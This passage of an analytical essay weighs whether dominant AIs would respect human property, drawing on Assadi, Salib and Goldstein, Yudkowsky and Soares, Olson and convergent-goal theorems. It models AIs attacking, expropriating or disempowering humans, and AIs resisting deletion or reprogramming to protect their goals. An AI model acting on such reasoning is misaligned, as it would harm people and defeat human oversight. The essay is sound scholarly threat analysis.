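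Assadi calls the security of property a focal point. In a coordination game, where each player does best by matching the others, a focal point is the choice that each player expects the others to make because it stands out. Two friends who agree to meet in Paris but forget to say where may both go to the Eiffel Tower. "Owners keep what they have" stands out because it is already the rule. An AI could follow this rule without liking humans, fearing them or trading with them. Assadi concludes that the rule would protect even pure rentiers, who live on the income from their property and produce nothing.

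Assadi thinks the need for secure property would restrain even a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Such an AI could work, invest and spend its income on paperclips, and would rebel only if it expected to get more paperclips that way, after allowing for the risk of failure. He therefore recommends giving AIs property rights, so that they have something to lose. This wouldn't restrain an AI that wanted above all to hurt people.

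Assadi argues that human instincts don't favour property much, so lacking those instincts wouldn't necessarily make AIs indifferent to it. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that hunter-gatherers practically oblige a hunter to hand his catch over to the group. They ridicule or shun hunters who keep too much, and sometimes kill them. Strong property rights seem to have come with large economies, which gives some reason to expect them among AIs, though it doesn't settle whose property the AIs would protect.

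Several historical cases are meant to show that taking property hurts the taker more than it seems to. Under War Communism, between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years. The world war and the civil war did much of the damage, so the effect of the policies alone is hard to isolate. War Communism is still good evidence that robbing producers is ruinous, since peasants could respond by growing less food. Human rentiers who produce nothing have no work to withhold, so the argument protects them only if seizing their property would make the AIs that do produce fear for their own.

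Assadi uses Alaska as an example of the strong choosing not to take from the weak. Excluding federal property, the state's total wealth is about $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because seizing Alaskans' property would destroy trust in property everywhere. The gain would also be rather small, at about $3,000 for each of the other Americans. If Alaskans owned nine-tenths of the country, other Americans might well decide to take it.

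Jefferson's government encouraged Native American tribes to take up modern farming, expecting that they would then need less land and could give up the rest without harm. Many tribes, including the Cherokee, did so, but Andrew Jackson's administration broke its treaties with them and moved them off their land to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and a lack of police to keep white settlers out. He argues that the removal also hurt Americans, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, and the Indian Wars grew worse.

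This case counts against his argument. The fear of expropriation did spread to other tribes, but white landowners had little reason to think they would be next, and their titles remained secure enough for the American economy to grow very fast. Expropriation can evidently stay limited to one group if everyone can tell who belongs to it.

Assadi's clearest example of total expropriation that may have benefited those who carried it out is nineteenth-century Tasmania. European colonists met a people with far simpler technology and no central authorities to negotiate with. The colonists killed many of them in a short war and removed the survivors to a penal settlement. Assadi infers that humans would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly confronted them. He expects less danger if many kinds of AI gradually join organisations that also include humans. He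 points out that Amazon is much better at organising people than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it leaves the man's property alone. But a state has authority over both Amazon and the man, and a world of independent AIs might have no equivalent.

### From one war to many bargains

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to have property, but for a different reason. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) starts from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. If the AI has goals its owner dislikes, the owner will want to delete or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent this. Since governments would back the owner, the AI has a reason to disempower humans in general. In the paper's model, "attack" means trying to settle the matter permanently, and "ignore" means leaving the other side alone. Each cell gives the AI's payoff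 first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by ignoring each other. The numbers are illustrative, but they reflect the assumptions that striking first is an advantage and that war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over.

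A law against deleting AIs might help, but only if a one-sided attack is worth enough to split between the two sides. Suppose the attack is worth 5,000, and the law guarantees the AI 1,500 of that if it obeys while humans exploit its work. The AI then prefers obeying to a war worth 1,000, and humans prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If the attack is worth only 3,999, no split works. The AI still needs more than 1,000, which leaves humans with less than 2,999, so they would rather leave it alone. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law, because every gain it gives the AI comes from them.

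Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that make both sides richer. In their example of an ordinary sale, each party gets a payoff of 3 if the seller delivers and the buyer pays. Without a court, either could get 5 by taking the other's contribution and giving nothing back, so they don't trade and are left with 1 each. A court that penalises cheating removes this temptation. An AI with contract rights could sell a vaccine formula for computer time. It would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who harmed it, since otherwise its trading partners could threaten it instead of offering it something in return.

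No court could enforce a promise by humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because breaking it might destroy both the side that would sue and the court. Many small sales can still keep the peace by making it more profitable than attacking. If each side gains 3 from every sale, 1,667 sales bring each side 5,001, slightly more than it would gain from a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of sales needed. That is too generous to their argument. If each sale is worth a fraction $d$ less than the one before, an endless series is worth

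$$3+3(1-d)+3(1-d)^2+\cdots=\frac{3}{d},$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if $d$ is below 0.06%. With one sale a day, this allows a discount of about 20% a year, which isn't demanding. With one sale a year, the AI would have to be extraordinarily patient. The discount should also include the chance that trade will end for some other reason, such as humans having nothing left to sell.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, peace is only one of two stable outcomes, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side does better to attack if it sees even a 0.1% chance that the other side will. If trade is worth 10,000, that chance has to reach 83%. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, partly because it would show that humans intend to cooperate. The gesture would be more convincing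 because it would involve a sacrifice, since humans could otherwise keep everything that weak AIs produce.

Some evidence suggests that commerce reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with one another have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people on each side had similar abilities, so these findings are weak evidence about trade between humans and much more capable AIs.

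The argument depends on human work remaining valuable, and it uses comparative advantage to explain how that could happen. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant takes a full hour but charges only $300. The lawyer still hires him, because doing the job herself would cost her $500 in fees. An AI that was better than humans at everything might hire people for the same reason, if doing their jobs would use up something it needed for more valuable work.

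Whether an AI would respect human property depends on what it is short of. If it needs specialised chips, it could hire humans to maintain its servers, because human workers don't use up chips. If it is short of energy, it has to compare the energy that humans use with what a robot would use for the same job. Salib and Goldstein admit that it might then prefer to take all the power stations and let humans starve. They also accept that their proposal fails against an AI that can defeat humanity with little loss to itself. The proposal could fail earlier if both sides knew when human labour would become worthless, because neither could expect peace after that date and each would have a reason to attack first.

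Assadi's argument avoids this difficulty, because AIs that fear one another have a reason to protect even useless humans. He also expects property rights to improve the AIs' goals, which Salib and Goldstein take as fixed. If AIs owned their wages, a company would recover an AI's training cost only if the AI chose to hand over some of its earnings, so companies would have to learn to make AIs that wanted to. That incentive seems real but limited, because an AI might repay its maker under a contract, as Hanson's copied lawyer repays her loan, and its other goals might still be dangerous.

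Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, Assadi's depends on there being many AIs. Salib and Goldstein model two players, humans and AIs, and think the first AI of human ability would plausibly be a single decision-maker, even with millions of copies. A lone AI of moderate power could still gain from trading with humans, but it would have no other AIs to fear.

Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, because copies could soon vastly outnumber humans and act together. Their proposal therefore requires someone to limit copying, which is what Bostrom wanted a singleton to do.

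### Whether AIs would protect only one another

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that AIs could secure their own property without respecting humans' property. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation among his neighbours as a thief. Similarly, two AIs could agree to respect each other's belongings while treating the rest of the Earth as unowned. Yudkowsky and Soares think all the AIs would much prefer this to pretending that slow, stupid primates own nearly everything.

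They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require its human residents to obey them. Nobody can predict when or how the change will happen, but the humans will eventually be in charge. Human ownership of a world run by AIs looks equally unstable to them.

Assadi replies, following the researcher Katja Grace, that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them, whereas AIs can talk to humans. This makes contracts possible, though it doesn't give humans anything to bargain with. He also notes that most ways of dividing the world into groups, even obvious ones, never lead to war. Wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology, or from the need to carry out a threat that was meant to deter. He sees no special reason for the sides to be humans and AIs rather than mixed coalitions or rival coalitions of AIs. But he thinks denying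 AIs rights would make that division more likely, because slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people.

These are good reasons to doubt that a war of extermination is likely. They are weaker reasons to doubt that AIs would expropriate humans, because taking property from people who can't fight back doesn't require a war.

Whether the fear of being next would protect humans depends partly on how much they own. Suppose humans own a share $h$ of all wealth, and AIs take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. This multiplies each AI's wealth by $1/(1-h)$. But each AI then runs an added risk $p$ that others will later do the same to it, leaving it with 1% of what it had at the start. An AI that cares only about its average wealth gains by joining in if

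$$\frac{1-p}{1-h}+0.01p>1,$$

or roughly if $p$ is less than $h$. An AI that values wealth by its logarithm, and so dislikes risk, is harder to tempt. The table shows the highest risk each would accept.

| Human share of wealth | AI that maximises average wealth | AI that values wealth by its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2% |

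AIs' fear of losing their own property therefore protects humans best when humans own little. The dangerous time is early on, when humans still own almost everything and AIs first become able to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares find it implausible that such an arrangement could last. If AIs earned property gradually while they were still too weak to seize it, humans might get through this period and keep a small share safely. The calculation leaves out the damage from fighting and the loss of trade, both of which give AIs more reason to leave human property alone.

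However, if every AI is certain that the boundary will stay between AIs and humans, then $p$ is zero and AIs gain from taking human property, even if there is little of it. The strength of Assadi's argument depends on whether AIs would trust that boundary to hold.

Working people could outvote pensioners and take their savings, but they don't, partly because they love their parents and partly because they expect to grow old themselves. AIs may not love humans and will never turn into them, but they may become obsolete. The best AI in the world this year could, in ten years, be slow, expensive to run and living off what it owns. If AIs had already taken humans' property because humans were no longer useful, the next generation of AIs could do the same to them. An AI that foresees this has a selfish reason to insist that owners keep their property even when they are no longer useful. It loses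 that reason if it can upgrade itself indefinitely, or if its successors share its goals and it therefore doesn't mind losing everything to them.

The boundary between humans and AIs might also be hard to draw. AIs might disagree about which side an upload belongs on. Some firms would have both human and AI shareholders, and some AIs would have lent money to humans. Cancelling all human property would hurt these lenders, so they would have reason to resist it. Still, people have often drawn cruel boundaries through mixed populations and found officials willing to decide the hard cases.

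Agreeing to secure property rights is attractive when nobody can predict who will be strongest later, and when the parties either dislike risk or gain a lot from investment, trade and specialisation. It isn't clear that AIs would meet these conditions. Copies of one general-purpose model might have little to gain from specialising or trading with one another. An AI confident of remaining the strongest would have less to fear from insecure property, though it would still lose if others stopped investing.

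Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may be able to verify one another's promises, using the kinds of inspection and joint construction that Assadi considers for treaties. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a deceptive one. Assadi doubts that such methods would be perfect, but they wouldn't need to be. If the table is roughly right and humans own a tenth of all wealth, a cautious AI would gain from robbing them as long as its own risk of being robbed next was below about 2%. The tools that might let rival powers limit copying without a singleton could therefore also let AIs rob humans without fearing each other.

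### Whether there would be many AIs

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses everyone else, since no other agents would be left to learn from its conduct. He thinks such a rapid rise would require a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. He gives this a 5–10% chance.

The estimate relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the key number, $r$, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. A simplified version shows why it matters whether $r$ is above 1. Let $S$ be software efficiency and $R$ cumulative research, and suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed supply of chips, so that better software means proportionally faster research:

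$$S=R^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=S.$$

Each doubling of $R$ then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about eight and a half months, and infinitely many would fit into 3.4 years, though physical limits would stop the process first. If $r$ is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last, and progress slows.

Whether a small lead grows or shrinks also depends on $r$. If a rival follows the same path six months behind and $r$ is 1.5, the leader's software starts out about 1.5 times as efficient as the rival's. That ratio rises to 8 when the leader has six months of the 3.4 years left, and to over 200 when it has five weeks left. If $r$ is 0.5, the ratio starts at 1.26 and falls to 1.04 after ten years. So several AIs of similar ability could easily coexist if $r$ is low, but if it is high, even close competitors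 might soon differ greatly in ability.

The evidence on $r$ is poor. Assadi most trusts an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for the chess program Stockfish, because Stockfish's developers kept a continuous record of code changes. That estimate is also the lowest he considers. Research on soybean yields and most other things that people can measure well gives values below 1, although estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that $r$ has been above 1 for AI in recent years.

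He lowers the probability of an explosion because recent progress also depended on more chips and more data. During an explosion the supply of chips would hardly change, and AIs would have to produce their own data. An AI can discover new facts about chess by playing against itself, but it can't learn geography that way. Lowering the probability from 50% to between 5% and 10% assumes that these shortages would prevent an explosion at least 80% of the time, even if $r$ has recently been above 1. They might, but nobody has observed those conditions.

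Assadi also argues that AIs will not overtake humans at everything all at once, because their mix of strengths differs from that of humans. He wrote in January 2026 that the best models could solve mathematics olympiad problems but had trouble booking a flight. He therefore expects a long period in which AIs work alongside people and come to depend on existing property law. Such lists of weaknesses go out of date within months. Even if AIs take over human work slowly, one of them could end up far ahead of the others.

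The chance of a software explosion therefore differs from the chance of a single dominant AI. An explosion might produce several winners if rivals stole the leader's methods in time. Even without an explosion, Salib and Goldstein suggest, the first AI of human ability might attract the investment that would have gone to its competitors. If its owner then ran a billion copies with the same goals, those workers might amount to only one agent. Yudkowsky and Soares would count the copies as one AI because they don't seriously compete with each other. They also say it is hard to say whether a single AI would dominate.

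Outsiders may also struggle to tell how far ahead the leader is. Salib and Goldstein mention that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company judged it too dangerous to release publicly. A developer with a much larger lead might have even stronger reasons to keep its best system private, so similar scores among public models are only weak evidence that no developer is increasing its lead.

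Evenly matched AIs could also agree to stop competing. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they might build one successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or merge their minds, to avoid the losses from rivalry. Such a merger would be easier if AIs became better at keeping promises to each other. After the merger, the new AI would have no other owners to alarm, so Assadi's reason for leaving human property alone would no longer apply.

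## What a sole ruler would gain from enforcing property rights

Assadi concedes this. He writes that if an AI could kill everyone by itself and build nanotechnology in three days, it would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything", meaning that restraint would not serve any of its goals. This is too strong as a general claim, because even a thief with no other owners to alarm can have reasons for restraint. Many kings could have taken everything their subjects owned but usually taxed them instead.

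### Why a bandit might settle down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) uses the career of Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China, to explain why a ruler would protect property. Feng taxed people heavily, but most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. A roving bandit takes all he can carry, since whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. People who expect this produce little, so there is soon little to steal. Olson's "stationary bandit", who holds a territory and expects to keep it, can also profit from next year's harvest. He does better by taking a predictable share of each harvest and stopping anyone else from robbing or killing the people who grow it. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, though a rancher does that only while cattle are the best use of his land.

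McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this idea into a model, which Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate. A selfish ruler chooses a tax rate $t$ and an amount $G$ to spend on public goods such as courts, policing and roads. Output, $Q(t,G)$, falls with taxes and rises with public goods. The ruler maximises the revenue left after paying for them, $tQ(t,G)-G$, which requires

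$$Q+t\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial t}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad t\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial G}=1.$$

According to the left-hand equation, the ruler raises the tax rate until the revenue gained from a higher rate equals the revenue lost from lower output. According to the right-hand one, it spends on public goods until the last dollar adds $1/t$ dollars to output. At a tax rate of one third, that is $3, of which the ruler collects $1. It would not pay for a court that cost $1 million a year and raised output by $2 million, but it would still provide basic order, because the gains are enormous.

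Suppose that owners would produce $Y$ if untaxed, and $Y(1-t)$ at tax rate $t$. The ruler's revenue is then $t(1-t)Y$, which is highest at a rate of one half. At that rate, the ruler gets $Y/4$, the owners keep $Y/4$, and the other half of $Y$ is never produced. At a rate of 90%, the ruler would get only 9% of $Y$. Even a purely greedy ruler can therefore have reason to let people keep half of what they earn.

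Olson also argues that rulers tax less if they earn income in the same economy, because taxes reduce that income too. In the illustration, a ruling group that earns a quarter of all market income, and pays the same tax rate as everyone else, does best with a rate of one third. If it earns half, its best rate is zero. A dominant AI might own far more than half of the economy, so its best rate would also be zero if it paid the same rate as humans. McGuire (2015) makes this assumption of a single rate explicit in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*. An AI that could exempt its own factories would go back to taking half of what humans produce.

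Humans under a stingy ruler might not gain by setting up a government of their own. Azfar and McGuire prove that a democratic local government, free to add its own taxes and public goods, would add neither. The ruler's tax rate is already higher than the residents would choose, so any further tax would cost them more than the extra services were worth. But the proof treats local and central services as perfect substitutes, so a local court might still be worth paying for if the AI provided nothing like it.

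### Short reigns and broken promises

A ruler who expects a short reign has less reason to respect property rights. According to Olson, a ruler gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield over his expected reign. If a mill is worth 10 and yields 1 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last five years will take it, and one who expects to last fifty will leave it with its owner. A king with no future to consider has the same incentives as a roving bandit. Olson could find no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who always respected their subjects' property. He attributes this to short horizons and uncertain succession, which an AI that did not age or expect a coup might avoid.

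He also points out that nobody can hold an absolute ruler to a promise, because it can overrule any judge. This matters when people have to invest before they are taxed. Suppose a machine costs its owner 10 to build, produces 30 and wears out within the year. If the ruler keeps to taxing half the output, the owner makes a profit of 5 and the ruler gets 15. But once the machine is running, the ruler would get more by taking all 30, and an owner who expects this won't build it. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Models often leave it out. Daron Acemoglu's *Political Economy Lecture 2* (2026), for example, assumes that the ruler sets taxes before anyone invests.

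A patient ruler can partly solve the problem by building a reputation for keeping its word. A ruler that took all 30 would fall behind an honest one in the third year if nobody ever built another machine. A singleton that expected to last for millennia would have more reason than any king to keep its word to people whose future work it needed.

### When the ruler can do the work itself

In McGuire's 2015 version of the model, output is $L^aG^{1-a}$, where $L$ is the subjects' labour, $G$ is the ruler's spending, and $a$ is between 0 and 1. If $L$ is zero, output is zero, however much the ruler spends. This fits a medieval king, who could not farm a whole country by himself, but an AI with enough robots could. Such an AI would have to compare the tax it would collect from an asset with what it would produce by running the asset itself.

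In the illustration, a farm yields the ruler at most $Y/4$ in tax, so the AI gains by seizing the farm if it could produce more than that there after paying for its own robots and energy. This threshold is a quarter of what the farmer would produce without taxes and half of what he produces with them, so he is in danger well before the AI is as good at farming as he is.

Seizure may have other costs, which raise this threshold. Suppose there are 100 similar farms, guarding a seized farm costs a tenth of $Y$ a year, and seizing one frightens the other 99 farmers into producing 1% less.

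| What the AI does | Output per farm at which seizure pays |
|---|---|
| Takes one farm, with no guards and no alarm | 25% of $Y$ |
| Takes one farm and guards it | 35% of $Y$ |
| Takes one farm, guards it and alarms the other farmers | 60% of $Y$ |
| Takes and guards all 100 farms at once | 35% of $Y$ |

Alarm matters a lot in the third case, because a small loss on each of 99 farms adds up to almost the whole tax from one farm, but it doesn't matter in the last case, because nobody is left to be alarmed. Fear among humans therefore does much more to deter a ruler from robbing a few of them than from robbing them all.

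A large one-time cost of seizing property, such as a war, deters only a ruler that doesn't expect to last long enough to recover it. Suppose seizing a farm costs $5Y$, and the AI would then produce $Y/2$ a year on it instead of collecting $Y/4$. The AI would gain an extra $Y/4$ a year and recover the cost in twenty years. It would leave the farmer alone if it expected to rule for ten years, but not if it expected to rule for a thousand. Patience therefore makes a ruler more dangerous to subjects it can replace, even though it leads the ruler to treat subjects it needs better.

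A clever AI could also design better taxes. If it knew each farmer well enough, it could charge him a fixed yearly fee. He would keep everything he earned beyond the fee, so he would produce the full $Y$. Suppose he needs at least $e^2/(2Y)$ in return for the effort of producing $e$, which is one way to get the response to taxes assumed above. He would then need $Y/2$ for producing $Y$, so the AI could charge him almost $Y/2$. This raises the threshold for seizure from $Y/4$ to $Y/2$. But the farmer would be hardly better off than if he didn't farm, so his property, though safer, would be worth almost nothing to him.

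People who own property but don't work are in a weaker position. Suppose output is $Y(1-t)^{\varepsilon}$, where $t$ is the tax rate and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly owners respond to taxes. The ruler's revenue is then highest at a tax rate of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the ruler charges 91% and gets about 72% of $Y$, while the owners keep about 7%. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, as it nearly is for bare land, the ruler takes all the income, which is little different from taking the land. Humans with no saleable labour would mostly own land and shares. A tax on shares would discourage humans from saving, but an AI that could do its own saving would lose little as a result.

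A ruler that needs people to work may not need to let them own property. Future of Freedom Foundation's *Power and Prosperity*, a review of a later book by Olson, describes his account of the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Stalin had abolished private ownership of the means of production and kept wages low, but workers who beat their quotas received tax-free bonuses, which gave them a reason to work harder. The reviewer objects that bonuses and threats couldn't make up for the lack of market prices, without which nobody could plan production rationally. That objection might apply to an AI too, but at most it would give the AI a reason to have markets, which need not include humans.

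As AIs improve, these thresholds matter less. An AI that could produce $100Y$ a year on the farm would give up $99.75Y$ by settling for the tax. Better tools may make the farmer more productive too, but the AI could use the same tools without him. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models several AIs bidding for humans as partners, where an AI without human partners keeps a fraction $\theta$ of its productivity. Competition can push the human share up to $1-\theta$, which is 20% if an AI on its own is 80% as productive and 1% if it is 99% as productive. A singleton would not have to bid at all, and however many AIs there are, the value of human cooperation goes to zero as they stop depending on humans.

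### Resources in places an AI does not care about

An AI that has no use for human workers might still leave humans alone if it had plenty of resources elsewhere and no interest in theirs. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a model to test this idea. The model universe consists of regions, each in some state. At every step, an agent divides its resources, such as energy, machines or technology, among the regions. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent gives a value to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every possible final state of that region equally.

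Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that may borrow resources from elsewhere but returns them and produces new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Suppose an agent is indifferent to the region where humans live, and a cheap lunch there would provide resources for a plan elsewhere that is better than anything the agent could do without them. Then every optimal plan includes taking resources from the human region.

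They extend the result to an agent that cares a little about the region. Let $u$ be the best it can do elsewhere without the region's resources, $u'$ what it can do with them, and $\Delta$ the most that the region's own state could matter to it. It will take resources there if

$$u'>u+\Delta.$$

For example, if the agent could achieve 100 without the region's resources and 110 with them, it will take them even if it cares about the region by up to 5. If it might care by as much as 15, we can't tell from the theorem whether it will take them.

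A simple example with strings of digits shows what this could mean for humans. Each digit is 0 or 1, and the agent can burn any digit to get one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a digit. It wants as many 1s as possible outside the human region. Suppose that region contains 0110, arranged as humans like it, and another region contains 0000. If the agent leaves the humans alone, it can burn two of the other region's digits to flip the remaining two, and ends with two 1s. If it burns all four human digits, it can flip all four of the others. Now suppose the agent also values the number of 1s in the human region, but gives each one three quarters of the weight of a 1 elsewhere. It then keeps the two 1s and burns the two 0s, so the humans still lose their arrangement.

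In these theorems, taking resources means any action that adds to the agent's supply, so buying grain from a farmer counts as much as driving him off his land. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the agent will trade whenever trade brings in more than force, but they expect a much more powerful agent to gain more by rearranging the human region than by trading with it. This is the same comparison as the one between the AI's own output and the tax, and it has the same result once humans are unproductive enough.

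They also reject the argument that an AI would ignore Earth because there is so much more energy in space. It could use both, and would have reason to collect Earth's resources if they were worth more than the resources needed to collect them. Each square metre of land gets around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things. Their argument seems right, and a patient AI would have time to collect even resources that took a long time to yield a net gain. But the gain could be very small compared with everything else the AI had, since all the sunlight that falls on land is about one part in 20 billion of the Sun's output. With $u'$ so close to $u$, even a tiny $\Delta$ would make the theorem inapplicable.

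These theorems depend on several assumptions. The agent knows the results of its actions and finds the best plan, though no real system could do either perfectly. It stands outside the universe it acts on, and any rivals appear only as predictable parts of their regions. The most important assumption is that the agent maximises. An AI that stopped when it had done well enough might leave humans alone, although Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that an easy way to do well enough is to build another agent that does maximise. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also formalised the claim that power is useful for many different goals. He concludes that the claim contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. The theorems are best read as a conditional claim that if an AI maximises something unrelated to humans, and can get more by force than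 by trade, its goals give it no reason to leave them their property.

### Markets inside a singleton

Bostrom emphasises that a singleton can contain many agents with different goals, unlike the ruler discussed so far, which is one agent with one plan. He suggests that a superintelligent singleton might deliberately increase its internal diversity if this helped it. Such a singleton might want property and prices for its own internal use.

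Prices can coordinate agents who know different things. Suppose a singleton has 1,000 spare chips and two laboratories that could use them. The first chip is worth about 1,000 to laboratory A and 600 to laboratory B, and each further chip is worth 1 less than the one before. The singleton doesn't know these values. It announces a price of 200, and the laboratories ask for 800 and 400 chips, which is more than it has. It raises the price to 300, and they ask for 700 and 300. This division gives the chips their highest total value, and the singleton only had to learn how many chips each laboratory wanted at each price.

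Laboratories that buy chips don't necessarily have property rights against the centre. Large firms often make their divisions pay one another for supplies, but head office can still close a division at any time. If both laboratories share the singleton's goals, neither will object if the centre takes back its chips for something more important. They could also report honestly how much the chips are worth to them, so the centre would use prices only to reduce communication.

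If the laboratories have different goals, they need more protection. Laboratory A might exaggerate its needs. A fixed budget would discourage this, because every chip it bought would leave less money for other things. The laboratory might also stop improving its equipment if the centre kept confiscating the results. To the extent that private information and unenforceable promises still obstruct bargains inside a singleton, the centre is to its subagents as Olson's bandit is to his subjects, and it has a reason to let them keep part of what they produce.

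The centre could gain all of this without letting humans hold property. In a scenario from *The benevolence of the butcher*, a forum post, about 10,000 people own all the AIs and robots, trade with one another and leave everybody else to fend for themselves. Their market still works well, because a market needs only enough traders to produce useful prices. Assadi himself lists rules that would exclude humans, such as allowing only AIs to own property, or only agents with superhuman skill at coordinating.

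Humans would be useful participants if they knew things that the singleton could not learn more easily in another way. At first they might know a good deal about such things as local conditions or their own trades. In the long run, they would know most about their own wants. A singleton that wished to please them could learn a lot from what they bought, but this information would be useless to one that wanted only paperclips.

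Humans might also keep their accounts because removing them would upset the subagents. But a sole ruler could compensate any subagent that had lent money to humans. If a human owns assets worth 200 and owes a subagent 50, the ruler can seize the assets, repay the subagent and keep 150. Subagents that expect to become obsolete, and see what happens to obsolete owners, are harder to reassure. This is Assadi's fear of being next, but inside the singleton. How much this fear protects humans depends on whether the subagents can verify that the ruler will treat them differently from humans, and on whether the ruler still needs them.

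### When protecting human property would pay

For an AI that wants only resources, leaving human owners in place pays if

$$T+C+F>S,$$

where $T$ is the yearly tax from their assets, $C$ the yearly cost of seizing and holding them, $F$ the revenue lost because other producers take fright, and $S$ what the AI would produce from the assets itself. Enforcing the owners' rights takes more than leaving them in place, since the AI must also stop others from robbing them. That pays only if policing adds more to tax revenue than it costs. If theft would halve a tax yield of 1, the AI would spend at most one half on preventing it. A dominant AI would therefore enforce human property for gain if policing paid for itself and at least one of these conditions was strong enough:

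- Human owners get much more out of their assets than the AI could, and it can collect enough of the difference in tax. This is most plausible early on, and becomes less so with every improvement in the AI.
- Seizure has costs that continue for as long as the AI holds the assets, such as permanent resistance or sabotage. A cost that it pays only once will not deter a ruler with a long enough future.
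- The AI depends on other producers, probably its own subagents, who would see the seizure of human property as a threat to theirs and whom it cannot cheaply reassure. This condition can outlast the usefulness of human work, but it requires a singleton whose parts still have separate interests and some reason to distrust the centre.

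## Reasons to protect humans once they are no longer useful

An AI that could do everything humans do, and no longer needed to reassure anyone, might still let humans keep what they own. It might care about them, feel bound by an old promise, or think that protecting them would take too few resources to be worth refusing. It might also worry about what some stronger power would think, or find humans interesting. Some of these reasons would weaken as the AI became stronger and better informed, but someone who hopes to live on her savings for ten thousand years needs a reason that lasts that long.

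### An AI that cares about humans

Suppose a singleton has human welfare as a final goal, meaning that it values human welfare for its own sake. If somebody proposed reprogramming it to care only about chess, it would predict that fewer humans would then live well, and it would refuse because it judges the proposal by its current goals. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have argued that most capable agents would protect their final goals for this reason. Greater strength would make such an AI better at looking after humans and at resisting tampering, so its reason to protect them need not lapse when they stop being useful.

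However, an AI might gain by changing its goals if other agents could read them and would treat it better afterwards. For example, a paperclip maximiser with hostile neighbours might agree to adopt goals they find less threatening. But a singleton has no such neighbours, at least until it meets another civilisation.

The argument applies equally to goals that leave humans out. An AI that came to power caring only about paperclips would guard that goal just as carefully, and nobody could persuade it to care about people later. Goal preservation therefore makes the first dominant AI's goals very important, but doesn't make that AI any more likely to care about humans.

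The AI's concern for humans may be threatened more by what it learns than by tampering. Oliver Habryka, who doubts that kindness to existing creatures would survive much reflection, compares it to a pre-modern person's concern for the gods in the sky and the spirits that make plants grow. That person's descendants lost this concern because they stopped believing in the spirits, not because they decided to be cruel to them. An AI might similarly conclude that "what humans want" was a confused idea.

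This analogy seems weak in one respect, because the spirits never existed, whereas humans would still exist and could tell the AI that they wanted to live. The analogy is more worrying for vaguer ideas, such as a person's true wishes or rightful property.

### People, choices and legal titles

An AI can care about humans without caring about their property. If a woman wanted to give everything she owned to a swindler, an AI that valued her welfare would stop her. It might even hold everyone's property in trust, if it could manage it better than they could. An AI that valued her choices would tell her about the swindler and then let her decide. An AI that valued only legal titles would record the transfer correctly and do nothing if she starved as a result.

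An AI that valued only property titles would do nothing for people who owned nothing. If all humans died, their estates might pass to companies that owned one another, and the AI would go on protecting those companies' titles.

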